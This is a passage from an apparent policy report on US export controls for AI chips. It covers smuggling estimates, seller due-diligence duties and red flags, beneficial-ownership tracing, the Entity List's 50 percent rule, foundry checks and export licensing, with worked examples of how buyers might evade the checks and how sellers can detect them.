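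The records also omit the buyers that probably matter most for computing power. Private AI developers don't have to publish their purchases, and military bodies can keep theirs secret. A contract may describe a server without mentioning its chips, and it usually doesn't explain how the supplier got them. C4ADS found another 50 shipments in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It considers its findings to be almost certainly an understatement. Its data on 56 chips is useful for finding particular buyers and suppliers, but is a poor basis for estimating a total.

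### Whether smuggling makes the controls futile

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled hardware is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the AI computing capacity located in China, which is the relevant comparison for export controls. It is also about 3% of the world's capacity, so Nvidia's description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, is defensible for the global market.

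*AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, describes the controls as "being systematically circumvented". ChinaTalk estimates that China smuggled in 452,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about as much as the 460,000 it imported legally. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks.

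ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to roughly another million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power. But renting was generally legal, so even perfect enforcement against smugglers would not have affected it.

The argument that the controls still restrict supply starts with how little AI computing power China can produce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would supply only about 5% as much as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026, even if it made twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate. Smuggling would have to fill a large gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes.

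Even if 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled, the top of Epoch's range, China would have about 2.8 million on its territory, or roughly an eighth of the world's total. According to Nvidia's annual report, China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about 26% of its revenue in fiscal 2022, the last full year before the first controls. The comparison is rough, and China has held back some imports itself, including the H20 after Washington allowed it again. Still, Chinese companies would very likely have bought more if they could have ordered freely. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

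Prices could help show whether smuggling has made the controls irrelevant. If it had, an H100 in Shenzhen would cost about the same as one in California. The evidence is mixed. Grunewald and Fist found a small premium, but Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One broker's order, worth roughly $50 million at the manufacturer's price, sold for $103 million. At about twice the manufacturer's price, a Chinese developer gets about half as many chips for its money. A regular series of Chinese street prices would be a better measure of how well the controls work than another estimate of the total number of chips smuggled.

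On these numbers, the claim that the controls are futile goes too far if the aim is to limit China's computing power for training and running large models, but it is much stronger if the aim is to keep chips from particular users. A laboratory that simulates nuclear explosions might need only a few hundred H100s, less than 0.1% of Epoch's median estimate. The controls could halve the total flow and still not prevent that purchase.

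## What sellers are required to ask

A few hundred H100s fit in about forty servers, so whether a weapons laboratory gets them may depend on what one seller asks one customer. American law lets a seller rely on what the customer tells it unless a specific rule requires a check or something about the order looks wrong, according to *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, BIS's general advice to exporters. If something looks wrong, the seller has a duty to inquire, and it should not ship if the answers don't explain the problem.

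### What counts as knowledge

Many export rules apply only to a seller that has "knowledge" of some fact, such as a buyer's plan to send the goods to China. BIS defines the word more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. A sales manager who strongly suspects that a Thai buyer is fronting for a Chinese one, and tells the staff not to ask, can therefore have knowledge without learning the answer. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, describes the high-probability test as an equal alternative to actual knowledge.

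The definition puts no number on "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not", meaning above 50%. It also proposed a "reasonable person" standard and a safe harbour that would protect sellers from liability if they met its conditions. The current definition still has the old wording.

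The difference matters most for a careless seller. If a compliance officer honestly fails to notice that a property company is ordering data-centre chips, a reasonable-person test would probably cover the mistake, but the present definition seems to require some awareness. Careful sellers are also worse off without a safe harbour, because they can't be sure in advance that their checks are enough.

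BIS also warns that what one employee knows can count as the company's own knowledge, and tells companies to make sure that such information reaches senior officials who can evaluate it. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for the sales to Company-1. But if the allegations are true, a board member knew where the servers were going, and BIS could argue in a civil case that the company therefore knew too. Super Micro would presumably answer that the men hid the scheme from it. But the sales brought the company revenue, which makes it harder to argue that the men acted only against its interests.

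### Civil fines and criminal charges

BIS can fine a company for some violations without showing that the company acted knowingly. Lawyers call this strict liability, and the federal appeals court in Washington accepted it for export fines in 1993, in a case involving Iran Air. It applies where a licence requirement depends on facts such as the item and the destination. Where a rule makes knowledge part of the violation, BIS has to show knowledge even to impose a fine.

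| What the seller did | Civil fine from BIS | Criminal conviction under the export-control statute |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped H100s to China without a licence after misclassifying them | Possible even for an honest mistake | Only if the seller acted willfully |
| Sold lawfully to a German company, which sent the chips on to China | Only if the seller had knowledge of the plan | Only if the seller willfully took part |
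| Sold to a German company without discovering its Chinese parent | Probably possible, since the headquarters rule makes no exception for ignorance | Only if the seller acted willfully |

Acting willfully generally means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, though not necessarily knowing which regulation it breaks. According to Morrison Foerster, the Justice Department takes the cases with evidence of willful or knowing misconduct, often while BIS pursues a civil case over the same events. Criminal cases therefore rely heavily on private messages, false labels and fake contracts to show what the defendant knew. A seller who only asked too few questions is unlikely to go to prison but may still face a civil penalty.

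A judge has kept important evidence out of one of the recent chip prosecutions. EconoTimes, surveying five cases, mentions "one decision excluding key evidence", but does not identify the case, the evidence or the judge's reason. How much the ruling matters depends on that reason. If the judge excluded the evidence because agents searched a phone unlawfully, for instance, the ruling would probably affect only that case. A ruling that limited how prosecutors may prove a defendant's state of mind could make all of these cases harder for them to win.

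The ruling is separate from the dispute in Houston over White House records, which concerned what prosecutors had to give the defence. That dispute was also partly about state of mind. Defence lawyers argued that President Trump's deliberations over chip sales to China might help show their client's innocence. Liz Cannon, a former supervisor of export cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors might call a Commerce licensing officer to explain that Trump's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time. That seems a good answer, at least for Trump's public announcement. He made it in December 2025, after the alleged shipments, so it can't have led anyone to believe they were legal.

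### Red flags

BIS's general list of red flags has 29 entries. Some are old and simple, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine installation, or an offer to pay cash for a sale that would normally be financed. Many newer entries concern chip factories. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) adds 11 for AI chips and servers.

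Several of these signs appeared in the criminal cases, but honest buyers can show them too:

| Red flag | Where it appeared | An honest buyer who might show it |
|---|---|---|
| The product does not fit the buyer's business | Janford Realtor, a property company | A bank building its first AI system |
| A freight company is the final destination | The "adapter" shipments, declared for an air freight facility near Toronto | A buyer whose shipping agent filled in the form badly |
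| The address is not a real place of business | Hao Global, which gave vacant office suites, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) | A start-up whose staff work from home |
| The buyer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | ALX Solutions, founded that month | Almost any AI company founded since |
| The site cannot show that it has enough power | ALX's customers, which allegedly lacked the infrastructure to use the chips | A data centre waiting for its grid connection |

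The flag about October 2022 is very broad, and the next one on the May 2025 list adds customers who received such chips before that date but whose orders then rose significantly. Together they cover nearly everyone who has bought AI hardware during the boom, except customers who bought early and whose orders haven't grown much. The flags give a seller of AI servers a reason to ask questions about almost every order, but they are too broad to be grounds for refusing a sale.

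BIS's general list of red flags now includes a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, particularly if the seller used to supply that company with the same goods. Nettrix, the server maker that former Sugon executives founded, fits this description. A supplier with a similar new customer today would have to find out whether that customer was doing the listed company's work.

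After an inquiry, the seller has to look at all the information again. If it can explain or justify the red flag, it may go ahead. If it ships without doing so, it risks BIS treating it as having had knowledge of the violation. A seller that still has concerns can either drop the sale or send everything it knows to BIS, usually as a licence application, and wait.

BIS does not specify how much proof is enough. A reasonable test is whether the buyer's answer addresses the specific concern that prompted the question. For example, even a genuine business licence does little to answer a question about electricity.

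The guidance also forbids what BIS calls self-blinding. For example, a company may not have its sales force tell customers not to discuss where the goods are going. A policy of avoiding bad news gives no protection, and BIS would usually count it against the company when setting a penalty.

Neither document creates a new licence requirement, and Morrison Foerster note that omitting any one measure does not necessarily make a compliance programme inadequate. The published lists still matter legally, because a seller that ignored a listed red flag will struggle to argue that it noticed nothing suspicious.

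### What the customer signs

BIS recommends that sellers of advanced chips get an end-user certification, its name here for an end-user statement, before they do business with a customer at home or abroad. The suggested contents include:

- the customer's name, address, website, line of business and role in the sale
- what it will do with the goods: use them, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power
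- the next customer's name and address, if it will resell them
- the name and address of the end user, if known, and the places of delivery and installation
- where the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents have their headquarters
- a promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same obligations on to later buyers
- a signature, with the signer's title and contact details

A cloud company should also attest that it is not giving Chinese-headquartered firms access to the chips for training AI models.

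A signed certification shows only that someone was willing to sign it. According to Click2Houston, Alan Hao Hsu produced false certifications that Hao Global's chips would stay in the United States, and he could easily have signed another. BIS suggests treating a refusal to sign as a possible red flag, but honest buyers may hesitate more than smugglers, who can sign immediately. A legitimate cloud company's lawyers, for example, will want to know how it can vouch for thousands of account holders.

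The statement is useful mainly because it gives the seller claims to check. BIS tells exporters to look for mismatches, such as a phone number from a different country than the supposed end user. If the statement names an installation address, the seller can ask about the building. A written statement also makes a later prosecution easier, because a buyer who named a false end user can't easily blame a misunderstanding.

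### An order for 200 servers

Suppose a company in Lisbon asks an American server builder for 200 eight-chip servers. At roughly $400,000 each, the order is worth about $80 million. The company is three months old and says it will install the servers in a data centre near Porto and rent out computing power. Neither the company nor any known parent is Chinese, so as far as the seller can tell, the sale needs no licence.

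The 200 servers need ten kilowatts each, or two megawatts. Cooling and other losses might add 30%, bringing the total to 2.6 megawatts. The Porto site has a supply of 1.5 megawatts, and its existing tenants use 1.1. The remaining 400 kilowatts would run about 30 of the servers.

The seller now has at least two red flags, the company's age and the shortage of power, and has to inquire. It should ask who owns the company, which takes a search of its own, and who is paying. It should also ask the following:

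| Question | Evidence that does not come from the buyer | How a dishonest buyer could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| What have the founders run before? | Former employers and customers | Hire a respected manager who does not know the plan |
| Who will rent the computing power? | Calls to those customers, on numbers the seller found itself | Ask a friendly company to confirm a fake contract |
| Where will all 200 servers run? | The site operator's written attestation, the grid company's figures and a visit | Take a short lease on a suitable site |
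| When will they start running? | The installer's schedule and the network design | Pay a consultant for a real design |

The Lisbon company might reply that the site is getting a bigger grid connection. The seller can ask the grid company for the date. If the upgrade is eighteen months away, 170 servers would sit in boxes losing value until then, so the explanation would leave unclear why the company is buying them now.

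The company might instead cut the order to 30 servers. It would then have enough power, but the seller should wonder why a customer with a business plan for 200 machines would accept 30. A buyer that wants hardware for resale can take whatever quantity the seller will approve and get the rest elsewhere. A good reason for the smaller number, such as a first customer who needs exactly that many, would largely resolve the problem.

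A third possible answer is that the company has found another site, with three megawatts free. The operator confirms the lease in writing. The seller sends an engineer, who finds an empty hall with working power and cooling, and the customers answer the phone. The seller has now explained both red flags and may ship.

The company could still have deceived the seller by running the servers for three months, then packing them up and sending them to China. If data centre space costs $200 per kilowatt per month, two megawatts would cost $1.2 million for the three months. That is 1.5% of the price of the servers, and probably much less than the markup they would sell for in China. The seller would not have broken the law by believing the evidence, because it did not know about the plan.

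The questions still help because they force smugglers to rent a building, recruit more people and wait. These steps leave records, and the people involved may talk. The questions would also stop a buyer who, apparently like the Janford defendants, had never thought about electricity.

BIS recommends additional scrutiny for data centres of ten megawatts or more, because they could train AI models for Chinese customers. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 770 of these servers, so the threshold would not help with this order. A smuggler can also avoid the extra scrutiny by spreading a large purchase over several smaller sites.

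The guidance does not require sellers to report orders they refuse, so the Lisbon company could go to another builder and give a better answer about electricity.

### Beyond the first buyer

The duty to inquire starts with information that reaches the seller, so it weakens with each resale. A builder that sells to a distributor can't be expected to interview a customer it has never heard of. But selling to a distributor does not end the builder's duty. BIS treats uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user as a red flag, particularly for goods such as advanced chips, where a seller would typically know who that is. It also treats an unknown installation address as a red flag.

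A seller cannot always learn who the end user is when it sells to a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe numerous smaller resellers around the world. A distributor often buys stock before it has a customer for it, so there is no end user to name yet. BIS's suggested statement allows for this by letting a buyer declare that it will hold the goods in stock. The seller can then only get the distributor's promise to ask its own customers the same questions, and the value of that promise depends on how well the distributor checks them.

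The May 2025 guidance also covers domestic customers. BIS published it seven months after Lenovo sold the first baseboards to Hao Global as a domestic order. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but that "here it's going directly through the U.S." Under the newer guidance, a seller would find it harder to defend asking a buyer fewer questions because the delivery address is in Texas.

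A seller may also have duties after the sale. If someone asks it to repair or upgrade a server, and it is unclear whether the server had the licence it needed, BIS treats the request as a red flag. The seller has to resolve that red flag before doing the work, even if its own sale was lawful.

### Whether it pays to ask

Chip companies argue that they can see only part of the market. After the Houston charges, an Nvidia spokesperson told Axios (*DOJ*, 2025) that "millions of controlled GPUs are in service at businesses, homes, and schools" and that the company would work with the government and its customers to prevent second-hand smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald, who favour stronger enforcement, agree that following every chip's full paper trail is not feasible.

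The argument about cost is weaker for large orders. If the checks on the Lisbon company took two employees a month and a trip to Portugal, they might cost $40,000, or 0.05% of the order. The same checks would make no sense for a shop that sells one graphics card. A sensible duty to check buyers would therefore grow with the size of the order, and large orders account for most of the computing power.

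Critics reply that a seller can profit from not asking. If the seller asks the Lisbon company about power and gets a bad answer, it loses an $80 million sale. If it doesn't ask, it may keep the sale, and its lawyers can later argue that nobody noticed a problem. The ban on self-blinding is meant to prevent this, but BIS also tells sellers that they need not verify what a customer says when there is no red flag. A seller that never looks up a data centre's power supply may just have been lazy, and BIS would have to show that it avoided the information deliberately.

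Fines can change sellers' incentives if they are large and likely enough. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, resolved civil and criminal cases over exports to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster reports that this included a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. In *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, Carlson (2025) points out that the BIS settlement was based on what the company had "reason to know", including what it was aware was highly probable, and not just on what it actually knew. Carlson sees a $5.8 million BIS settlement with another company in August 2024 as an early sign of this shift. Companies can also face probation, annual compliance reports and compulsory audits. These cases did not involve AI servers, and prosecutors have charged neither Lenovo nor Super Micro.

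The statute allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, which is $160 million for the $80 million order. If the builder's profit is 10%, it makes $8 million. On money alone, the fine deters it only if the chance of having to pay is above 5%. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diversion. If BIS could show that the seller knew in one out of every five detected cases, the chance would be exactly 5%. BIS usually settles for less than the maximum, so the real deterrent is probably weaker, although a large company also risks losing its reputation and its right to export.

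The chance of a penalty also depends on whether officials pursue the cases they have. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports insiders' claims that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies obstructed such investigations. One source said cases "died inside Commerce", and department investigators turned to the FBI. If these claims are true, sellers had less to fear from BIS than its published guidance suggests.

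Avellar and Grunewald suggest having accredited outside auditors review whether exporters followed BIS guidance when checking customers, although BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors yet. They rate the idea as moderately effective, which seems about right. An auditor reading the Lisbon file could easily see that nobody had asked about electricity, and a seller that expected the audit would have a reason to ask. But if the file contained a genuine lease and a site visit report, the auditor would probably approve it, even if the servers had already left for China.

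## Finding out who owns a buyer

The builder in the Lisbon example also had to find the company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the register. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters mostly collect documents and general information, such as the company's address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and accounts. Only some compare these with a local business registry.

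### Tracing a company through the records

Suppose a data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia, orders servers from an American builder. A thorough search would go roughly like this:

1. The compliance team buys an extract from the Malaysian registry itself, because the buyer could alter a copy. The extract lists the company's address, founding date, share capital, directors and shareholders.
2. If a shareholder is another company, the team repeats the search in that company's home country. It continues until it reaches a person, a government or a company with publicly traded shares.
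3. The team looks up the directors' other companies. Someone with two hundred directorships is probably a professional who lends out a name. Names alone are weak evidence, because thousands of people are called Wei Zhang, so the team also needs a birth date or the name in Chinese characters.
4. It searches for other companies at the same address, or with the same phone number or website registration. A website registration helped reporters connect Hao Global's Hong Kong funder to a firm in Shenzhen.
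5. It looks for the company and its relatives in trade records. Data firms sell shipment records from countries that release them, and these may show that a sister company has been sending servers to Hong Kong.

Trade records have large gaps. American export filings are closed to the public, many countries publish only totals, and a new company has not shipped anything yet. The company registry is also imperfect because the company supplies the information. But the company filed it before this sale, usually with a penalty for lying, so it is harder to tailor to the seller's questions.

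In this example, a Singapore company, X, owns 30% of the Johor company, a Chinese company, B, owns 25%, and a Malaysian investor owns the remaining 45%. B is on the Entity List, but the team would find it only by checking the shareholders' names as well as the buyer's. The team has to search the Singapore registry to learn that another listed company, A, owns 60% of X.

### What the registers show

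How far the team gets depends on where the companies are registered. Many governments now collect the names of beneficial owners, but mostly for their own use:

| Place | What anyone can look up | Government record of beneficial owners | Who can see that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on the state; often a manager or registered agent, seldom the owners | Only for foreign companies registered to do business there | Authorities, and banks with the customer's consent |
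| Singapore | Directors and registered shareholders, for a small fee | Central register of people with about 25% or more | Authorities |
| Malaysia | Directors and registered shareholders, for a small fee | Central register of people with 20% or more | Mainly authorities |
| Hong Kong | Directors and registered shareholders, for a small fee | No central register; each company keeps its own, for people with more than 25% | Authorities |

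The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury's FinCEN, which would have given the United States a fuller record of ownership. In March 2025, however, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Delaware does not ask for the owners' names when someone registers a limited liability company, so an American builder can learn more from public records about a company in Johor than about one in Delaware.

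That gap matters because Janford Realtor and Hao Global were both American companies. Lenovo could not have looked up Hao Global's owner in the Treasury's register, since sellers never had access to it. But investigators who had found one suspicious company could have used the register to find others with the same owner.

A seller can get around some of the secrecy by asking the buyer for a copy of its ownership filing. A Hong Kong company, for instance, has to keep its register of controllers in the city, so it can produce a copy quickly. The filing may be false, but if the buyer refuses to provide it, the seller has reason to ask why.

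Owners can also stay hidden by keeping their stakes below the reporting thresholds. If three listed companies each hold 17% of a buyer through intermediaries, they own 51% of it together, but none of them has to be reported based on the size of its stake alone.

### The Entity List and its addresses

The team compares every name it finds with the Entity List. A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce, adds foreign companies, universities and people to the list by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. The standard for adding a name, according to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the party threatens American security or foreign policy interests.

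Each entry on the Entity List has its own licence requirement. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), a seller needs the licence whenever a listed party is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. The list does not cover US persons, so BIS could not have put Janford or Hao Global on it.

BIS can also list an address. It began doing so in 2024, according to Kharon, a company that sells ownership data. If fifty companies share a listed suite in Hong Kong, a sale to any of them requires the licence specified in the entry. A smuggler can't avoid this requirement by registering a new company at the same address.

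The seller has to allow for different spellings of the same address. In BIS's fictitious examples, "Suite 3, 4/F" matches "Room 03, 4th Floor", and "FaYuen Street" matches "Fa-Yuan Street". If the seller can't be confident that two addresses differ, it should treat them as the same. If a listed company operates at an address that BIS has not listed, an order from another company at that address is only a red flag.

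Address entries are useful against people who set up many companies through one office. But renting another office costs a smuggler about as little as registering another company, and honest tenants at a listed address also need licences.

### The 50 percent rule

For most of the list's history, an entry covered a company's branches but not its subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is a separate legal entity. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS listed the subsidiary too. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to every foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. The Treasury has long used the same threshold for sanctions. The rule also covered affiliates of companies on a separate list of military end users and affiliates of some sanctioned parties.

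The rule is not in force. It applied for six weeks, until the United States suspended it under a trade deal in which China suspended its new controls on rare earths. The suspension covers affiliates of all listed companies, including those with no Chinese connection (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026 (BIS, 2025), but days before that, BIS extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing talks on a broader deal with China, according to Kharon.

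The rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. A builder taking orders now for spring delivery has to check ownership as if the rule will be in force.

Until then, a listing does not automatically cover a subsidiary. But BIS warns that a subsidiary, or even an unrelated company, probably breaks the law if it acts as a front for a listed company. It encourages sellers that know they are dealing with an affiliate to make sure the goods are not ultimately for the listed company.

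### How to count the shares

Companies A and B are both on the Entity List, and neither owns half of the Johor company. There are two plausible ways to add up their stakes.

A's indirect stake in the buyer could be counted as only 60% of X's 30%, or 18%. Adding B's 25% gives 43%, which is below the threshold. Alternatively, X could count as a listed company because A owns more than half of it. X's whole 30% would then count, and the total would be 55%.

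The rule uses the second method, so the Johor company would need a licence if the rule were in force. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, says sellers should not multiply the ownership shares through the chain. It quotes a BIS example in which a listed company owns 50% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third. The third company is covered, although the listed company's economic share is only 25%.

The method can also work in the buyer's favour. Davis Polk, another law firm, describes a case under the Treasury's version in which a listed company has about 70% of the economic interest and the restrictions still do not apply. BIS has not repeated that example, but Davis Polk expects it to count the same way. The table puts these cases in the same terms, with a variation on the Johor company:

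| Who owns what | Total under the rule | Multiplied through the chain | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of X; X owns 30% of the buyer and B owns 25% | 55% | 43% | Yes |
| The same, but A owns only 49% of X | 25% | 39.7% | No |
| A owns 50% of X; X owns 50% of the buyer | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| A owns 49% of X; X owns 60% of the buyer and A owns 40% directly | 40% | 69.4% | Probably not |

In the second row, A has sold 11% of X, which reduces the total under the rule from 55% to 25% because X no longer counts. A could sell those shares to a friendly investor and keep effective control of X, since the rule depends on ownership, not control. But BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a red flag, so a hardware seller that knew about A would still have to ask questions.

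The restrictions also pass only downwards, from a listed company to the companies it owns. If the parent company of A, which is listed, also owns an unlisted sister company, the rule does not cover the sister. A group that loses access through one subsidiary can try to buy through another, as long as the second is not a front for the first.

BIS considered a 50% threshold easier for exporters to apply than a lower one, because they already use 50% for sanctions, but it invited comments on lowering the threshold. At 25%, the rule would cover the Johor company because of B's stake alone. A lower threshold would also cover many companies in which a listed investor has little influence.

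### What a nominee can hide

Suppose X transfers its 30% to an accountant in Kuala Lumpur, who privately agrees to vote as X wants and pass on the dividends. The accountant is now a nominee shareholder, someone who holds shares in their own name for another person. The register shows the accountant with 30%, B with 25% and the Malaysian investor with 45%.

Both methods now give 25%, because the seller has no X to multiply through or count in full. If B also uses a nominee, the visible listed share is zero.

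X presumably still owns the shares under the rule, so the sale would still need a licence. BIS says it can hold sellers liable without showing fault, and that they have a duty to determine ownership. If a seller knows that a foreign company has a listed owner but can't establish the percentage, it has to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception. This is a sensible default when ownership is uncertain, but the records here look clear.

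Some governments require companies to disclose nominees. Since 2025, Singapore's company registry has shown the public which directors and shareholders are declared nominees, but only the authorities can see whom they act for. A smuggler can still hide a nominee from sellers by leaving out the declaration.

A seller is more likely to detect a nominee by asking where the money for the shares came from. If the Johor company has raised $40 million from its shareholders, the accountant should have paid about $12 million for 30%. Few accountants have $12 million, and one who does should be able to show where it came from. If X lent the accountant the money, the accountant's bank records will lead the seller to X, provided they are genuine.

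### Stricter checks and outside audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS require deeper checks in high-risk cases. The seller would collect the buyer's ownership structure with percentages, the names of its directors and main shareholders, its intended use of the hardware, and the addresses of its facilities. The seller would then screen the buyer against five government lists, including the Entity List and the list of military end users, and certify to BIS that it had verified the beneficial owners and resolved any red flags.

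Tracing every ownership chain by hand is slow, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using software from companies such as WireScreen, which searches corporate filings for links to restricted organisations. It can find in seconds that two companies share a director in Shenzhen, for example, but they note that it may miss a well-hidden owner if its data is incomplete or outdated. They think BIS may eventually need to accredit these platforms.

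They rate the enhanced checks as moderately effective, meaning the checks give real assurance but a sophisticated evader can get past them. They based these ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. The information the checks need is easy to obtain, since most of it is public or comes from the customer.

The weakest part of the proposal is how it decides which cases are high-risk. Avellar and Grunewald would use BIS's red flags, so the deeper search would begin only after a seller had noticed something odd, and a well-prepared front company gives no such signs. Order size would be a better trigger, because a smuggler can't hide it from the seller without splitting the order.

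They suggest requiring their proposed outside audits for any customer that buys more than a set number of chips in twelve months. The auditor's report would follow a standard machine-readable format. BIS software would then compare the reports with licences and shipment records and flag any large customer without a report. Without this check, an exporter could avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer had crossed the threshold.

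A buyer could still split its orders. If the threshold were 500 chips, ten shell companies could buy 400 each and get 4,000 without an audit. The software would count them as ten small customers unless it had ownership data to connect them. BIS would need to add up purchases by owner, and nominees would again make the owner hard to identify.

Ownership can also change after the sale. Avellar and Grunewald say that the enhanced checks can screen buyers before export but can't monitor them continuously. A Chinese company could buy the Johor company a month after the servers arrive. The servers would stay in the same building with the same legal owner, so it is not obvious that this would count as a transfer to a new end user. A seller could require the buyer to report any change of control, but would have little leverage once paid.

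### Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

A buyer's owner can matter for advanced chips even if nobody in the ownership chain is on the Entity List, because the 2023 headquarters rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China. BIS confirmed at the end of May 2026 that the rule still applied.

Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese AI firms had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One source guessed that they had bought hundreds of thousands. If that is right, the purchases were similar in scale to Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling into China, which excludes chips that stay abroad.

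The article calls the purchases legal, which is doubtful if the 2023 rule applied throughout. But Morrison Foerster describe a lack of clarity after BIS dropped the January 2025 rule, because parts of that rule repeated earlier guidance. A seller accused over a sale from that period could reasonably argue that BIS had caused the confusion, although civil liability does not generally depend on intent.

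Ownership tracing works well against companies that bought openly because they thought it was allowed, since they had no reason to use nominees. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, gave the example of a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia, which a compliance team could identify in an afternoon. Now that BIS has clarified the rule, companies that still want the hardware have more reason to hide their ownership or to rent computing power instead.

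The parent test is also unclear for some buyers. Two Chinese-linked shareholders together own 55% of the Johor company, but neither owns a majority. It may therefore have no ultimate parent in China and fall outside the test, though the 50 percent rule would cover it. A company that a Chinese businessman owns personally is another difficult case, because a person is not a parent company.

The BIS rule of November 2026 goes further by requiring data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons, including individuals, in China and other embargoed countries. There is no minimum percentage. The investigation is part of complying with new limits on renting out computing power, and a small Chinese stake does not by itself mean that the sale needs a licence.

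### Who is behind a chip design

Foundries have a similar problem with the companies that send them designs. After TSMC made dies for Sophgo that ended up in Huawei's processors, BIS introduced the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025. Under the rule, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has official approval or authorisation, or the foundry can show otherwise.

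A foundry has to treat an unknown designer's chip as restricted until it has evidence otherwise, whereas a server builder may generally trust a new customer until something looks wrong. Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on certain customers, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

One way to overcome the presumption is to show that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The foundry can check the designer's claim because it makes the chip and knows how big it is. The usual limit is 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Other limits apply to chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use.

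The House Select Committee on the CCP calls this exception "a fundamental flaw". A Chinese designer could stay just below the limit, leave out the memory and still get a chip that performs better than the United States allows China to buy. The committee wants BIS to abolish the exceptions and approve designers faster. Faster approval would matter a lot to honest start-ups, which would otherwise have no way to get an advanced chip made.

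BIS did part of this in November 2026 by reducing the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in a country where the chips need a licence. Those countries now include Singapore and Malaysia. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the change sharply cuts back a fast track through approved packaging companies, which assemble and test finished chips. The aim is to stop Chinese firms from ordering through paper companies in third countries. Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms may lose work because of the change.

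A Chinese designer can still try to order chips through a paper company with a nominee owner in a country without a licence requirement. The foundry would then have to look for the real owner using the same registers and software as a server builder. But it can also ask to meet the engineers, and a paper company doesn't have the large team needed to design an advanced chip, which takes a year or more.

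Sophgo would have been harder to catch by checking its ownership, because it was a real design company with its own engineers. TSMC could not have learned that the dies were for Huawei even from a complete list of Sophgo's shareholders.

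## Export licences as a record of the end user

A foundry or server builder usually keeps what it learns about a customer in its own files. But if the sale needs a licence, the seller has to name the end user to the government and wait for permission before shipping. Most of the orders behind the recent prosecutions went through without a licence application, because the buyers named countries where the hardware didn't need one.

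### What an application adds

Suppose the Johor company wants 200 servers and the sale needs a licence. The American builder files an application that names the purchaser, the consignees and the end user, and gives the quantity, value and intended use. BIS can pass it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have thirty days to recommend approval or refusal. BIS can also send an officer to visit the buyer before deciding.

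Licensing officials may have intelligence reports and old export filings that sellers cannot see. They can also see applications from competing sellers. After one manufacturer turned down the alleged GPU Partnership group, the group tried to order another 500 servers. The supposed users were in Thailand, so both orders would need a licence today, and the same office would receive both applications.

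An approved licence covers a stated quantity for the named parties, usually for four years. BIS can add conditions, such as a ban on moving the servers or a duty to report their installation. Breaking a condition or lying on the application is a violation. Prosecutors can compare what happened with what the applicant told the government, which makes a later case easier to prove.

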